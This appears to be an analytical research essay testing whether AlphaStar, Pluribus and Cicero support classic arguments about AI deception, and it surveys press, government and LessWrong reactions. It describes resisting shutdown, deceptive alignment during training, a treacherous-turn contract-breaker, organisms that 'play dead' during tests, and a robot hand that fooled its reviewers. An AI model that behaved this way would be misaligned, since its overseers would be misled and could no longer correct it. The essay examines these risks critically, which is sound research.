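*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. It describes several "drives", tendencies that any sufficiently advanced system will have unless its designers counteract them. These drives arise because some things help with almost every goal. A chess-playing robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so if it can foresee this, it has a reason to prevent it. It also has a reason to acquire more energy and computing power, because they would help it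 play better. In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro predicted that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Deception isn't one of Omohundro's drives, but it follows easily from them. He expected a powerful system to try to work around any barrier, and a suspicious owner is a barrier. His argument rests on reasoning about goals, not experiments, so *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses his paper as a forecast, classes it as philosophical argument and expert judgement.

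In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked which abilities would let an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, includes social manipulation and strategising, which means achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. AlphaStar and Cicero seem to have early, narrow versions of these two abilities. But Bostrom's case also depends on the AI's goals. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's main argument, includes the claim that a system's abilities do not determine its goals, so a cleverer machine need not have better ones.

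The book excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* describes what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is weak, and does so more convincingly as it gets smarter, but strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Excellent test results in a sandbox, a closed environment, prove little because an AI with hostile aims and enough foresight would produce the same results.

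Bostrom also says a treacherous turn could happen without any earlier pretence. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might give helpful answers and earn money for years, until it becomes intelligent enough to work out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal better.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), published a month before the Pluribus paper, Evan Hubinger and colleagues explained how training could produce the pretence. Training adjusts a neural network until it scores well on the developers' objective. The network may itself become an optimiser, which searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own, and this can differ from the developers' objective. In deceptive alignment, the network has learned what the developers are selecting for and performs well only so that training won't change its own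 objective.

Their toy example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. The developers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is corner B. It makes five runs, and only the first two are training. If it goes to B in either of those, the developers' method permanently changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once in total. If it pretends to share their objective by going to A in both training runs, it reaches B in all three remaining runs. With only one run after training, it would reach B once either way and gain nothing by pretending.

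Hubinger and colleagues name three conditions for deceptive alignment. The system must have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its network. It must have some model of the objective that training selects it for. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually. They call deceptive alignment hypothetical and treat whether these conditions are likely as a separate question from whether they are possible.

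### The argument in five steps

None of these works sets out the whole argument in one place, but their claims fit together like this:

1. A system that is good at achieving a goal will mislead others when that helps.
2. Attempts to train it to be honest can fail.
3. Its ability to mislead carries over to settings outside its training.
4. It has aims that its overseers would thwart, and it understands this.
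5. It therefore misleads its overseers.

A system that misleads other players is some evidence for the opening claim, but the conclusion requires a system that misleads the people who build and supervise it.

| Claim | AlphaStar | Pluribus | Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleads others when that helps | Plausible, unproven | Yes, if a bluff counts as misleading | Probably, in some cases |
| Honesty training can fail | Nobody tried it | Nobody tried it | Partly supported |
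| The ability carries over | No evidence | To human opponents, within poker | To human opponents, within Diplomacy |
| Has aims its overseers would thwart, and understands this | No sign of it | No | No |
| Misleads its overseers | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |

### When does breaking a promise pay?

Pluribus is the clearest case of the three of a system learning to deceive by pursuing a goal, because it taught itself to bluff, though a well-balanced bluff may not mislead anyone. AlphaStar's feints remain unproven. Cicero probably misled some allies who relied on its promises, but Meta never rewarded its language model for winning, so Cicero is poor evidence that pursuing a goal teaches a system to lie.

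The claim also applies only when misleading others helps. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much it helps in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), published two weeks after Cicero's debut. Their agents played only each other and used no ordinary language. Before each turn, two agents could agree to a contract, which was a simple peace in one version of the experiment and fixed every move by both sides in the other. Agents that made contracts and kept them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not communicate.

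The researchers then wrote agents that broke contracts. The simplest agreed to a contract, then chose its move as if the contract did not exist. A more sophisticated one considered several moves, simulated the next turn assuming its partner would keep the contract, and picked the move with the best expected result. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts. With a threefold advantage over each of six honest players and no draws, one contract-breaker would win 33% of the games and each honest player would win 11%.

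Punishment changed this. Some agents stopped dealing with a contract-breaker for the rest of the game, which reduced its advantage. Others retaliated by choosing moves that maximised

their own chance of winning − the contract-breaker's chance of winning.

When these punishers outnumbered the contract-breakers, breaking contracts became a losing strategy.

Kramár and colleagues tuned a contract-breaker to play against six punishers. It kept all its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one was high enough and the other players' ability to retaliate was low enough. With the best settings, it won only 1.7% more often than a punisher in the peace version and 1.0% more often in the other version. If no games were drawn, a 1.7% advantage would mean winning about 14.5% of games while each punisher won 14.25%. In the peace version, the tuned agent kept 99.8% of its contracts, and in the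 games where it broke one, it waited on average until turn 82 of 101.

Whether a capable player misleads others therefore depends heavily on how the others respond. Cicero's planner didn't account for how a broken promise would affect trust later in the game, so it lacked the calculation that kept DeepMind's tuned agent honest for most of the game. The league was also anonymous, so Cicero's opponents couldn't recognise it by name in the next game and refuse to deal with it.

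The tuned agent behaves much like the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn. It cooperates while the others can punish it and turns on them when they can't. An inspector who checked its contracts would find about 499 in every 500 kept, and could easily conclude that it was trustworthy. But the researchers wrote this pattern into the agent and tuned only the two thresholds. Their study shows that a late betrayal can benefit an agent, but it doesn't show that a system would come up with one. They also point out that human players do the same thing, and suggest that the design of Diplomacy makes this an effective way to win.

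Punishment did not solve the problem permanently either. It hurts the punishers too, so agents that went on learning might stop punishing, or start breaking contracts themselves. Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games against the same opponents would give agents more reason to cooperate.

### What went wrong with Cicero's honesty

Meta tried to make Cicero honest. No one tried this with AlphaStar or Pluribus, which made no statements that honesty training could have corrected, so they provide no evidence about whether such training works.

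Park and colleagues take Cicero as proof that AI systems "can still unexpectedly learn to deceive" when their makers try to build honest ones. Cicero is weaker evidence than that, because most of its messages matched its plan when it sent them. The main problem was that Cicero could meet Meta's target for honesty perfectly and still abandon an ally five minutes later.

Cicero supports a modest version of the claim, that developers can train for honesty and still leave out part of what people mean by it. The goal in Bostrom's example, "make the sponsor happy", also leaves out something important. Cicero gives no evidence for the stronger version, that a system trained against deception finds ways round the training, because its training never rewarded the language model for a successful lie.

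### Can the ability leave the game?

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post from a research project at Utrecht University, argues that Omohundro's chess scenario is impossible by definition. It appeared in December, a month before AlphaStar's debut. According to the post, a chess program looks for good moves in a search space its designers have defined, and its goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power will help it find better moves, but it will never consider hurting its opponent. The post adds that designers should expect trouble if they extend the search space to the outside world. For example, someone who teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent.

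This describes AlphaStar and Pluribus well, since they could only make game moves. The objection is weaker against Omohundro, who was writing about systems advanced enough to model how their actions affect the world.

Cicero is a mixed case. Its planner searched only through Diplomacy moves, but its messages were free text, read by people who thought a human had written them. Its remark about a girlfriend gave a person a false belief about something outside the game, but if the remark was only imitated small talk, it doesn't show that Cicero's planning extended beyond the game.

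Some of this behaviour carried over from training to new opponents within the same game. Pluribus learned to bluff against copies of itself and then bluffed professionals it had never encountered in training. Cicero learned from recorded and simulated games and then broke commitments to live opponents. The rules and rewards stayed the same in both cases, so the transfer was small. AlphaStar also went from simulated opponents to human ones, but no feint has been proven, so we can't assess whether feinting transferred. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) recommends board games as closed environments for studying communication. Because they are closed, experiments in them can't show what a system would do elsewhere.

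A laboratory could use the methods behind these systems, such as self-play or planning combined with a language model, to build a new system for a real task. If misleading people helped with that task, the new system could learn to do it from scratch, even though Pluribus itself can only play poker. For anyone worried about harm, it makes little difference whether a system carried the ability over from a game or learned it anew because of the same incentive.

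### Opponents and overseers

None of the three systems appears to meet the conditions for deceptive alignment. AlphaStar's reward covered one match, Pluribus's objective was the chips won or lost in one hand, and Cicero's planner estimated the score of one game. Nothing in these goals gave a system a reason to keep further training from changing it.

They also had no evident knowledge of being trained, and a system that doesn't represent its training can hardly wait for it to end. AlphaStar received information about the map and its units, and Pluribus received information about cards and bets. Pluribus also estimated how its hand looked to other players, but those estimates were only about its cards. Cicero had the richest view of other people. Bakhtin, Hu and colleagues (2022) say that it infers the beliefs and intentions of the players it talks to, but it had no model of Meta's researchers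 or what they might do to it.

In two of the three cases, the system's goal did not conflict with what its overseers wanted. DeepMind wanted AlphaStar to win, and Brown and Sandholm wanted Pluribus to win. Meta wanted Cicero both to win and to be honest, which could conflict, and Cicero's filters blocked some of what the language model wrote. But Cicero did not plan around the filters.

Of the three systems, AlphaStar is the easiest to imagine having a hidden objective. The developers of Pluribus and Cicero wrote the search procedures that chose those systems' moves, and specified what the procedures should maximise. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building in the optimisation like this can help prevent a network from acquiring an unwanted objective. AlphaStar's choices came entirely from a trained network, so it could in principle have learned to pursue something other than winning.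 But a system whose objective doesn't extend past the next training update has no reason to hide it, and AlphaStar's would have shown in its play. AlphaStar did sometimes play strangely, for example by walling itself into its own base, but a mistake is a simpler explanation than a hidden objective.

None of the three is known to have misled its developers, and Meta could inspect Cicero's plans.

Simpler systems had already come closer to the argument's conclusion. Park and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and evolve. Researchers tested the organisms and removed those that replicated fast, but some evolved to "play dead", replicating slowly only during tests. In a 2017 experiment, OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by rewarding it when human reviewers approved. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera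 so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

Neither system needed to understand that it had overseers. The researchers kept whatever passed their test, and appearing to do the task was easier than doing it. A system can therefore mislead its overseers without the aims and understanding that the classic argument assumes. In 2019, the robot hand was a better warning than Pluribus's bluffs that training could produce a machine that misleads its evaluators.

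### Does deception require an intention?

On the traditional definition, which Park and colleagues take from the philosopher James Mahon, lying means saying something you believe is false to make the listener believe it. The philosopher Roy Sorensen requires only that speakers assert something they don't believe. AlphaStar's feints and Pluribus's bets weren't assertions, so only Cicero could have lied on either definition, and only if it had beliefs.

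Park and colleagues' own definition avoids this problem because it depends on what a pattern of behaviour achieves, not on intentions. It excludes a broken fuel gauge, whose false readings don't promote any outcome, but includes the robot hand. Their reason is practical, since a person who acts on a false belief suffers the same harm whether or not the machine meant to mislead them.

Park and colleagues add that some AI systems may have beliefs and goals. According to functionalism, a leading theory in the philosophy of mind, a state counts as a belief or a desire because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. On some versions of the theory, we have good reason to attribute a goal to a system if doing so explains its behaviour well. Park and colleagues apply this to the girlfriend remark, which they explain by Cicero's goal of winning by gaining trust.

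The example is weak evidence for their case, because imitation of human players is a simpler explanation. Counting how often Cicero made up personal details in different situations could help to decide between the two explanations. If it did so to gain trust, it should have done so more often when it badly needed an ally. If it was imitating people, it should have done so whenever a human player would have mentioned such things.

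Some researchers think a language model has no beliefs. Some of them describe it as playing roles, and others as a "stochastic parrot" that predicts words without understanding them. Park and colleagues reply that a system can still adopt a deceptive role or predict misleading words, and that people need to know when it does.

The broad definition of deception works well for the claim that goal-driven systems mislead others when it helps them. It doesn't support the claim that a system has aims its overseers would thwart and understands this, because that claim is about what the system represents. Examples collected under the broad definition therefore don't show that AI is already scheming against its makers. A sceptic can rule out scheming by showing that a program had no intentions, but such a program could still mislead people, as the robot hand misled its reviewers.

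### Did the players agree to be misled?

A natural objection is that these systems wronged nobody, because poker players expect bluffs, StarCraft players expect feints and, as Kramár and colleagues note, the rules of Diplomacy make no agreement binding. Cicero's opponents are a partial exception, because they accepted the risk of betrayal without knowing that one of the players was a machine.

The players' consent is a convincing defence of the bluffs and most of the betrayals. But consent settles whether a bluff is wrong, and the classic arguments are about what a machine is able and inclined to do. A bluff that the rules allow is still evidence that the machine can mislead an opponent.

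The objection is stronger against conclusions about what a system is inclined to do. These games reward players for misleading one another, so a system that misleads in them may or may not do so where the rules forbid it. People who bluff at poker don't usually cheat their families, because they have learned that different standards apply at home. Pluribus was trained only on poker, where a bluff was just another bet, so its play can't show whether a more general system trained by similar methods would recognise a setting where people expect the truth.

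As of November 2022, the three systems gave moderate support, mainly from Pluribus, to the claim that optimisers mislead others when it helps, and some support to the claim that honesty training can fall short. They also gave good reason to doubt that a machine would bluff only if its programmers told it to, or that a developer's assurance of honesty was enough. They added no evidence for deceptive alignment, since they showed almost nothing about whether the ability to mislead would carry over to other settings and nothing about whether an AI would come to see its overseers as an obstacle.

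## How much alarm did the press, the public and governments show?

When these systems appeared, the dangers journalists wrote about were nearly always things people might do with the technology. They mentioned the fear behind the classic arguments, that an AI might act against the people in charge of it, mostly as a joke.

The table counts 26 news stories and commentaries from around the time of the launches, each once under its most prominent theme. They come from newspapers, broadcasters, science magazines, the business press, and technology and gaming sites. The sample gives a rough idea of how common each theme was.

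| Most prominent theme | AlphaStar | Pluribus | Cicero | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific milestone | 6 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Contest between human and machine | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Useful applications | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Misuse by people | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weapons and military use | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Jobs, wealth and corporate power | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All stories | 10 | 10 | 6 | 26 |

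The sample is small and not random. It consists of 26 English-language stories that are still easy to find online, and a story from a gaming site counts as much as one from a national broadcaster. Some stories could go under two headings, and one that opens with a milestone may raise a worry further down. No story in the sample led with loss of control, but that does not show that there were none elsewhere. Even if the sample were random and that theme led as much as 11% of all coverage, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.89²⁶) of finding no examples among 26 stories.

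### Milestones, matches and jokes

Half of the stories presented the systems mainly as scientific progress. Typical examples are SiliconANGLE's *With new AlphaStar system, DeepMind racks up another AI first* (2019) and Inquirer Technology's *AI program beats pros in six-player poker* (2019), which sums up the result as "Mission: accomplished". *AI beats professionals at six-player Texas Hold 'Em poker* (Lu, New Scientist, 2019) said that AI had "finally cracked" the biggest challenge in poker.

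Reporters took some of this framing from the developers. Facebook calculated that Pluribus would have made about $1,000 an hour if each chip had been worth a dollar, and called this a decisive margin of victory. Bloomberg News' *Facebook built a Texas Hold 'em poker bot* repeated both the figure and the phrase. Smithsonian Magazine quoted David Silver, one of AlphaStar's developers, as saying that StarCraft had emerged "by consensus" as the next grand challenge. The AI researcher Toby Walsh disputed this in The Conversation. He pointed out that only four of the 13 programs in the latest StarCraft tournament came from academic or industrial laboratories, and that DeepMind's paper had 42 authors, far more than the number of people building such programs in the rest of the world.

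Other stories covered the launches as sport. In a Washington Post report on Pluribus, which appears in NDTV's list of articles *Poker Face*, Joel Achenbach described Jason Les as "representing his species" against a "ruthless" program.

Some of the coverage joked about machines taking over. When DeepMind revealed AlphaStar's results in January 2019, Newcomb (2019) wrote in Fortune, in *Have Hope, Humanity*, that the "robot overlords" were still on their quest but that Komincz's single win left a little hope. In October, *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster* opened by saying that the rise of the machines had come a step closer. Three years later, PC Gamer published *Now Zuckerberg's building AIs to destroy us meatbags in grand strategy games*. The writers clearly expected readers to know the idea of an AI takeover and to find it funny that a StarCraft or Diplomacy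 program might be the start of one.

Journalists noticed the bluffing and deception too, so the lack of alarm can't be explained by reporters missing what the systems did. Quartz called poker "an arena of deceit" that people had once thought belonged to human cunning alone, and Science News described algorithms that can "plot against several adversaries". Two headlines about Cicero mention deception directly: Creative Collaboration's *Meta researchers create AI that masters Diplomacy, tricking human players* (2022) and Screenshot Media's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans*. These writers mostly treated deception as a measure of how hard the game was, which made a program that could manage it more impressive.

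Only one story in the sample was mainly about applications, but many others mentioned them. Newcomb quoted a tweet in which Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, suggested weather prediction and climate modelling. Fortune mentioned drug research and factory management in October 2019. Brown suggested business negotiations and cybersecurity when he spoke to Fortune (2019) about Pluribus, but said that neither he nor Facebook had any immediate plans to commercialise it. USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022) suggests uses for Cicero including virtual exercise coaches and assistants that haggle over plane fares.

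### What worried Vice

Vice ran the most openly anxious headline about AlphaStar, calling its victory as worrying as it was impressive. The article describes AlphaStar's three-pronged Stalker attack on Komincz as historic and "maybe slightly unsettling", but its main concern is who will own and profit from such technology.

DeepMind said on its website that AI could help with climate change and health care. Vice's writer replied that many causes of those problems are already well understood and that no amount of computing power will remove them. He argued that automation was weakening the position of many workers while people rich enough to invest in AI grew richer. He accepted that there were good reasons to worry about "sci-fi AI singularity nightmares", but he thought the technology and the "overlords we have already" deserved at least as much concern.

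This alarm is real, but it has little to do with what AlphaStar did in the game. The argument about wages and ownership would have been just as strong if Komincz had won all his matches. An earlier passage comes closer to the classic worries. The writer notes that it is hard to know why AlphaStar makes any given choice. It might send pointless commands because it copied the habit from human players, or do something no human has tried because other versions of itself had trouble defending against it. Programmers don't always know what a system has picked up from its training data, which he calls a huge issue in AI research. That is a concern about control, but he raises it in the middle of a technical explanation and doesn't return to it.

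### War games and real wars

StarCraft is a game about war, and by October 2019 journalists were asking whether AlphaStar might be relevant to real wars. The BBC's *DeepMind AI achieves Grandmaster status at Starcraft 2* includes a section on whether the aim was to develop AI to fight wars. DeepMind had pledged never to develop technology for lethal autonomous weapons, and Silver told the BBC that AlphaStar didn't change that. In his view, saying that AlphaStar had a military use was like saying that a chess program could lead to one. He told Fortune that company policy was never to help develop military applications, and that StarCraft's science-fiction setting was too remote from real fighting for the game to have a direct military use.

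Silver was right about the program itself, which could only play StarCraft. But he and his colleagues also argued that the work would be useful outside the game. The BBC reported that DeepMind expected it to benefit technologies such as robots, self-driving cars and virtual assistants, because they too must make decisions with incomplete information. Military commanders must do the same, so if the methods carry over to driving, they might also carry over to planning a battle, despite the game's science-fiction setting. Silver could promise only that DeepMind wouldn't do that work, and the company had just published its methods in *Nature*.

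Such a promise does not bind other people who use the same techniques. In July 2015, two of DeepMind's founders were among the first to sign an open letter urging governments to ban work on lethal AI weapons. Wired recalled the letter when a later Pentagon-funded competition ended with an AI pilot beating a human F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The AI pilot used a technique that DeepMind had popularised, but it was not AlphaStar, and DeepMind's founders had broken no promise.

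Walsh gave the most serious warning about weapons. In The Conversation, he responded to AlphaStar's success by arguing that robots were already planning wars as well as fighting them. He wrote that in 2020 Turkey would deploy drones on its border with Syria that could identify, track and kill people without human intervention. He called this a terrible development because computers cannot make moral decisions about who lives or dies. For decades, computers had also helped generals plan. During the Gulf War, AI scheduling tools organised the build-up of forces in the Middle East, and a US general told Walsh that the savings equalled all spending on AI research up to then.

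Walsh would welcome computer support for generals if it reduced civilian deaths and friendly fire. But he thought handing a general's full responsibilities to a machine would go too far, because international humanitarian law depends on holding someone accountable, and only humans can be held accountable. He ended by asking why companies like Google were building programs to win virtual wars instead of more peaceful games if they didn't want people to worry about computers taking over.

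AlphaStar gave Walsh an occasion to repeat his warning about autonomous weapons, but no new reason for it. He had been giving that warning before AlphaStar, and his examples were Turkish drones and Gulf War logistics. He also didn't think AlphaStar was much of a breakthrough. He pointed out that nearly forty years earlier, in 1981, a program called Eurisko had won the US championship of Traveller, a strategy war game in which players design fleets of ships. The organisers changed the rules to keep computers from winning, but Eurisko won again the next year, and its creator retired it when they threatened to abolish the tournament.

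The BBC also quoted a reason for calm from Gary Marcus, an AI expert known for his scepticism about such results. He said these techniques need massive amounts of data and very stable situations, like games, and that researchers had struggled to make them work in the real world.

### The Army and the poker program

The poker research had a more direct military connection than the StarCraft research, although poker looks less like war. Simonite (2019) reports in *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes to Work for the Pentagon* that Sandholm founded a company called Strategy Robot in early 2018 to adapt his laboratory's game-playing technology for government uses, such as war games and simulations for military planning. In late August 2018, the company received a two-year contract with the US Army worth up to $10 million. The contract supported the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon agency that tries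 to speed up the military's adoption of new technology.

The contract came almost a year before the Pluribus paper, so it can't have been an official reaction to Pluribus. The technology came from Libratus, the earlier two-player program. Still, the contract shows that officials could respond to a poker victory by seeing the technology behind it as a tool they might want.

When Pluribus came out, Quartz asked what its funders hoped to get from it. The Army Research Office had been giving Sandholm's university laboratory more than $100,000 a year for three years. The grant was for research on using game theory to steer the evolution of living organisms, to defeat diseases or engineer bacteria that clean up toxins. Purush Iyer, who ran the office's research on what it calls adversarial reasoning, was interested in treatments for infected soldiers. He said this kind of AI research could also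 model dogfights or help policymakers in a crisis like the apparent sabotage of oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. The Army had a limited budget, he said, and wanted "the maximum punishment" for anyone who attacked.

Facebook promised in its press release that the poker-specific code would not be used for defence applications. A spokesman, Ari Entin, explained that the defence side had been "front and center" during the Libratus project and that Facebook wanted people to know where it stood. Sandholm said that the new code could only be used for poker anyway, so the promise was easy to keep. It did not cover the general method, which was the valuable part. Brown told Quartz that the techniques were very general and could work in many settings. When the conversation turned to defence, he stressed that "this is a poker bot".

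Brown and Silver each had good reason to say that his work would matter outside the game, since that was its scientific purpose, but when asked about weapons, each described his system as just a game program. Both descriptions are accurate, the first of the method and the second of the finished program. But readers who heard only the second could reasonably conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

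Quartz's story covered this in more depth than any other Pluribus story in the sample. The remaining worry about Pluribus in the sample was about poker itself, with a Business Insider writer suggesting that such programs could badly disrupt online games because people would grow wary of opponents they couldn't see. Brown and Sandholm had withheld their code for much the same reason.

### Scams and false diplomats

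Meta published Cicero's code, which led to the sharpest warning about any of the three systems. The warning appeared in The Washington Post's *Meta's new AI is skilled at a ruthless, power-seeking game* (2022), which other outlets were carrying by 1 December, the day after ChatGPT's release.

Kentaro Toyama, an AI expert at the University of Michigan who had read Meta's paper, told the newspaper that "these things are super scary" and could be used for evil. He thought criminals could copy Cicero's code and use its negotiating skill to write emails that swindle or extort people. He said someone might also train the language model on diplomatic cables, such as those released by WikiLeaks, and have it impersonate a diplomat in messages to a foreign power. He compared AI to nuclear power, and said that dystopian science fiction would become fact if governments didn't start to regulate the harmful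 uses.

Brown answered that Meta had safeguards to block toxic messages and filter out deceptive ones, but he accepted that the concern applied to Cicero and other language models. Someone who copies the published code can also remove Meta's filters.

To use Cicero's code, a fraudster would have had to replace its planner, which could only evaluate moves on a map of Europe, with one that could plan a fraud. The language model had learned to write like a Diplomacy player, and Toyama assumed in his second example that someone would retrain it. The larger danger was that Meta had shown how to combine a plan with persuasive text. Meta's researchers had raised the same danger in the supplement to their paper. The newspaper also overstated Cicero's strength by saying that it wins more often than not, which an average score of 25.8% in a seven-player game doesn't support.

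Other articles gave similar warnings, usually near the end. The story republished by Creative Collaboration has one paragraph on how the technology could manipulate people by impersonating someone. USC ICT's article lists political manipulation, financial scams and the extraction of sensitive information. In it, Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiating machines at the University of Southern California, said that manipulation isn't necessarily bad, since a program might persuade someone to make healthier choices. But he wanted guardrails. He said people should know they are dealing with an AI and that it won't lie to them, and ideally they should consent.

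Meta's league games, in which nobody told the players about Cicero, did not meet that standard. But Gratch was talking about future products, and neither he nor Toyama criticised the experiment in these articles. Both warned that people could misuse Cicero's successors.

Walsh feared what armies would do with AI, and Toyama feared what criminals would do with it. In both cases the danger comes from the people using the AI, which does what they want. Neither they nor Gratch warned of an AI that acts against its makers. Vice and The Washington Post both mention the idea of machines controlling the world without ridiculing it, but as a general background fear. Neither explains how a program that bluffs or breaks promises might make that outcome more likely.

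### Did governments react?

Governments had taken an interest in game-playing AI before. The BBC reported in its story on AlphaStar that after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, the Chinese military published a document saying the result showed "the enormous potential of artificial intelligence in combat command". Beijing later announced that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had its own programme to master Diplomacy, according to USC ICT, and Gratch had advised the programme early on.

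Like the Army's contract with Strategy Robot, these were responses to an opportunity. An official who thinks a system could help win wars may also fear an opponent having it, but that fear of falling behind is a reason to build more such systems.

There is much less sign of interest from legislators and regulators. The BBC, Quartz and The Washington Post each reported no response from them to the system it covered, and Toyama complained that there was little regulation of how the public uses such models. But these three articles date from the launches, so they can't show what happened later. Confirming that no parliament or agency discussed AlphaStar, Pluribus or Cicero before 2023 would require a search of the records of debates, hearings and consultations, since the press might not have reported, for example, a passing mention of AlphaStar in a hearing about AI and defence.

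### Viewers and polls

There is even less evidence of how the public reacted. More than 55,000 people watched the live stream in which DeepMind revealed AlphaStar's results in January 2019 (Stokel-Walker, 2019, *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II*). That is a large audience for a research announcement, but many of the viewers were probably StarCraft fans who wanted to see professionals play. The figure does not show how many viewers came away worried.

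Search statistics and page views have the same weakness, because a person who looks up Pluribus may be frightened of it or may want to get better at poker. They could still show how sharply interest rose around each launch and how soon it faded, which would be a useful comparison between the three systems. ChatGPT appeared eight days after Cicero, so a rise in searches about AI in the following weeks could have come from either.

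The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked Americans about their concern over AI in 2021, in December 2022 and again in 2023. The timing makes it hard to tell how any one system affected public concern. The first survey took place about two years after AlphaStar and Pluribus, and there was no earlier round to compare it with. Cicero and ChatGPT both appeared between the first and second surveys, along with other AI developments. The Washington Post mentioned two from 2022 that had unsettled people: a former Google engineer's claim that the company's chatbot was sentient, and AI-generated art that fooled the judges of a contest. By the 2023 survey, Americans had been using and reading about chatbots for months.

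Better timing wouldn't have solved the problem, because a poll of the whole public can't detect a change of mind among the few people who follow a story like this. Suppose that 5% of Americans heard about Cicero and that a fifth of them became concerned about AI as a result. National concern would rise by 5% × 1/5, or one percentage point. Now suppose that two polls, one just before the launch and one just after, each questioned 10,000 people, and that about 40% of them were concerned. The margin of error on the difference would be

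1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 10,000) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 points, so the polls could easily miss the effect. (The figures are invented, and real polls usually have somewhat larger margins because their samples are not perfectly random.)

To measure how worried people become when they learn what Cicero did, pollsters could have described it to a random half of their respondents, asked everyone the same question about AI, and compared the two halves. This wouldn't have shown how many people were worried in November 2022, because most of the public had probably never heard of Cicero.

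## How did AI researchers and people already worried about AI react?

People who already expected advanced AI to be dangerous were the most likely to recognise any warning in AlphaStar or Cicero. Many of them post on LessWrong, where discussion of both systems began within days. The threads represent a small number of unusually interested people and miss anyone who was alarmed but kept quiet, so they can't replace a survey. But the participants explained the reasons for their views at length.

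### AlphaStar's missing strategy

In early November 2019, a few days after the *Nature* paper, a LessWrong user who used to watch a lot of StarCraft published *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (RL is reinforcement learning). The user was impressed that AlphaStar had learned useful concepts such as "attack that unit" or "stay out of its range" in a game with far more possible situations than Go, when it could only select things and issue commands.

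One post argued that AlphaStar had not learned strategy. It had a few good openings for each race and executed them very well, but it rarely adapted to its opponent. The post attributed this to a lack of causal reasoning. A human player can think, "If I do this, they could do that, so I'd better do something else." AlphaStar's league reached such conclusions by trial and error. When some agents found a counter to a strategy, the agents using that strategy lost, and others replaced them. This process takes a lot of computation and leaves the system without a good response to strategies that never came up in training.

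One of the post's examples is the placement of buildings. Where a single building goes hardly matters, but the overall layout matters a great deal when an army attacks. In one game as Terran, AlphaStar trapped its new units behind its own factories. Terran buildings can lift off and move, but AlphaStar destroyed one instead and started rebuilding it before the units could get out. The other example is Zerg, a race that depends on reacting to what scouts find. AlphaStar's Zerg agents settled on early attacks that are easy to stop if the opponent expects them. Its Protoss and Terran agents therefore never practised against a Zerg player who prepares for a long game, and they did worse against humans who played that way.

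Some commenters on the post disagreed. One asked what "genuine causal reasoning" meant, since DeepMind's Go network plays at a professional level without looking ahead, even in positions it never saw in training. This commenter thought causal reasoning was one more kind of computation, which training could find if the network was big enough. AlphaStar's network had about 80 million parameters, and the commenter guessed that matching a human would take between a trillion and a quadrillion. Another argued that the real world has even more possible situations than StarCraft, so learning to cope with a huge number of them *is* progress towards AGI.

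The post had accused DeepMind of giving up on beating the best players while pretending to have won. Its author soon withdrew that accusation, but stood by the analysis, after a newer version of AlphaStar won four of five games against Serral, the 2018 world champion. In the game it lost, AlphaStar kept building units suited to stopping an early attack while Serral's late-game army destroyed them. Another commenter thought the result made AlphaStar look stronger than it was, because Serral had no warm-up and could not use his own equipment. A streamer at the same event won seven of his ten games against AlphaStar.

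How professionals later played also supported the sceptics on one point. AlphaStar's habit of building extra workers had looked like a possible discovery because it protected the economy against raids. Professionals played 1,003 games in the GSL, a leading StarCraft league, between AlphaStar's debut and the end of 2020. A commenter who followed the league knew of none in which anyone had copied the habit for that purpose.

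All of this was about how close AlphaStar was to general intelligence, and hardly anyone discussed whether it misled its opponents. One commenter in the thread came closest, reporting that Vinyals and Wünsch had gone on a StarCraft talk show and shown AlphaStar trying and failing to hide a dark shrine, a building that lets Protoss train invisible soldiers. The commenter mentioned this only as evidence of how well AlphaStar understood scouting.

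LessWrong's editors featured the post in 2020 because they saw the same weaknesses in GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year. The author still agreed with the post and was calm about AlphaStar as it was, but added that neither AlphaStar nor GPT-3 would necessarily be safe if someone scaled it up massively, because it might develop an objective of its own.

### Cicero's mixed reception

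On the day Meta announced Cicero, the blog post *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022) called it "fabulous work" and noted that the players hadn't known about it. (FAIR is Meta's AI research laboratory.) The mood on LessWrong was less cheerful, and several people joked about the "torment nexus", a name for something a science-fiction writer invents as a warning and a technology company then builds.

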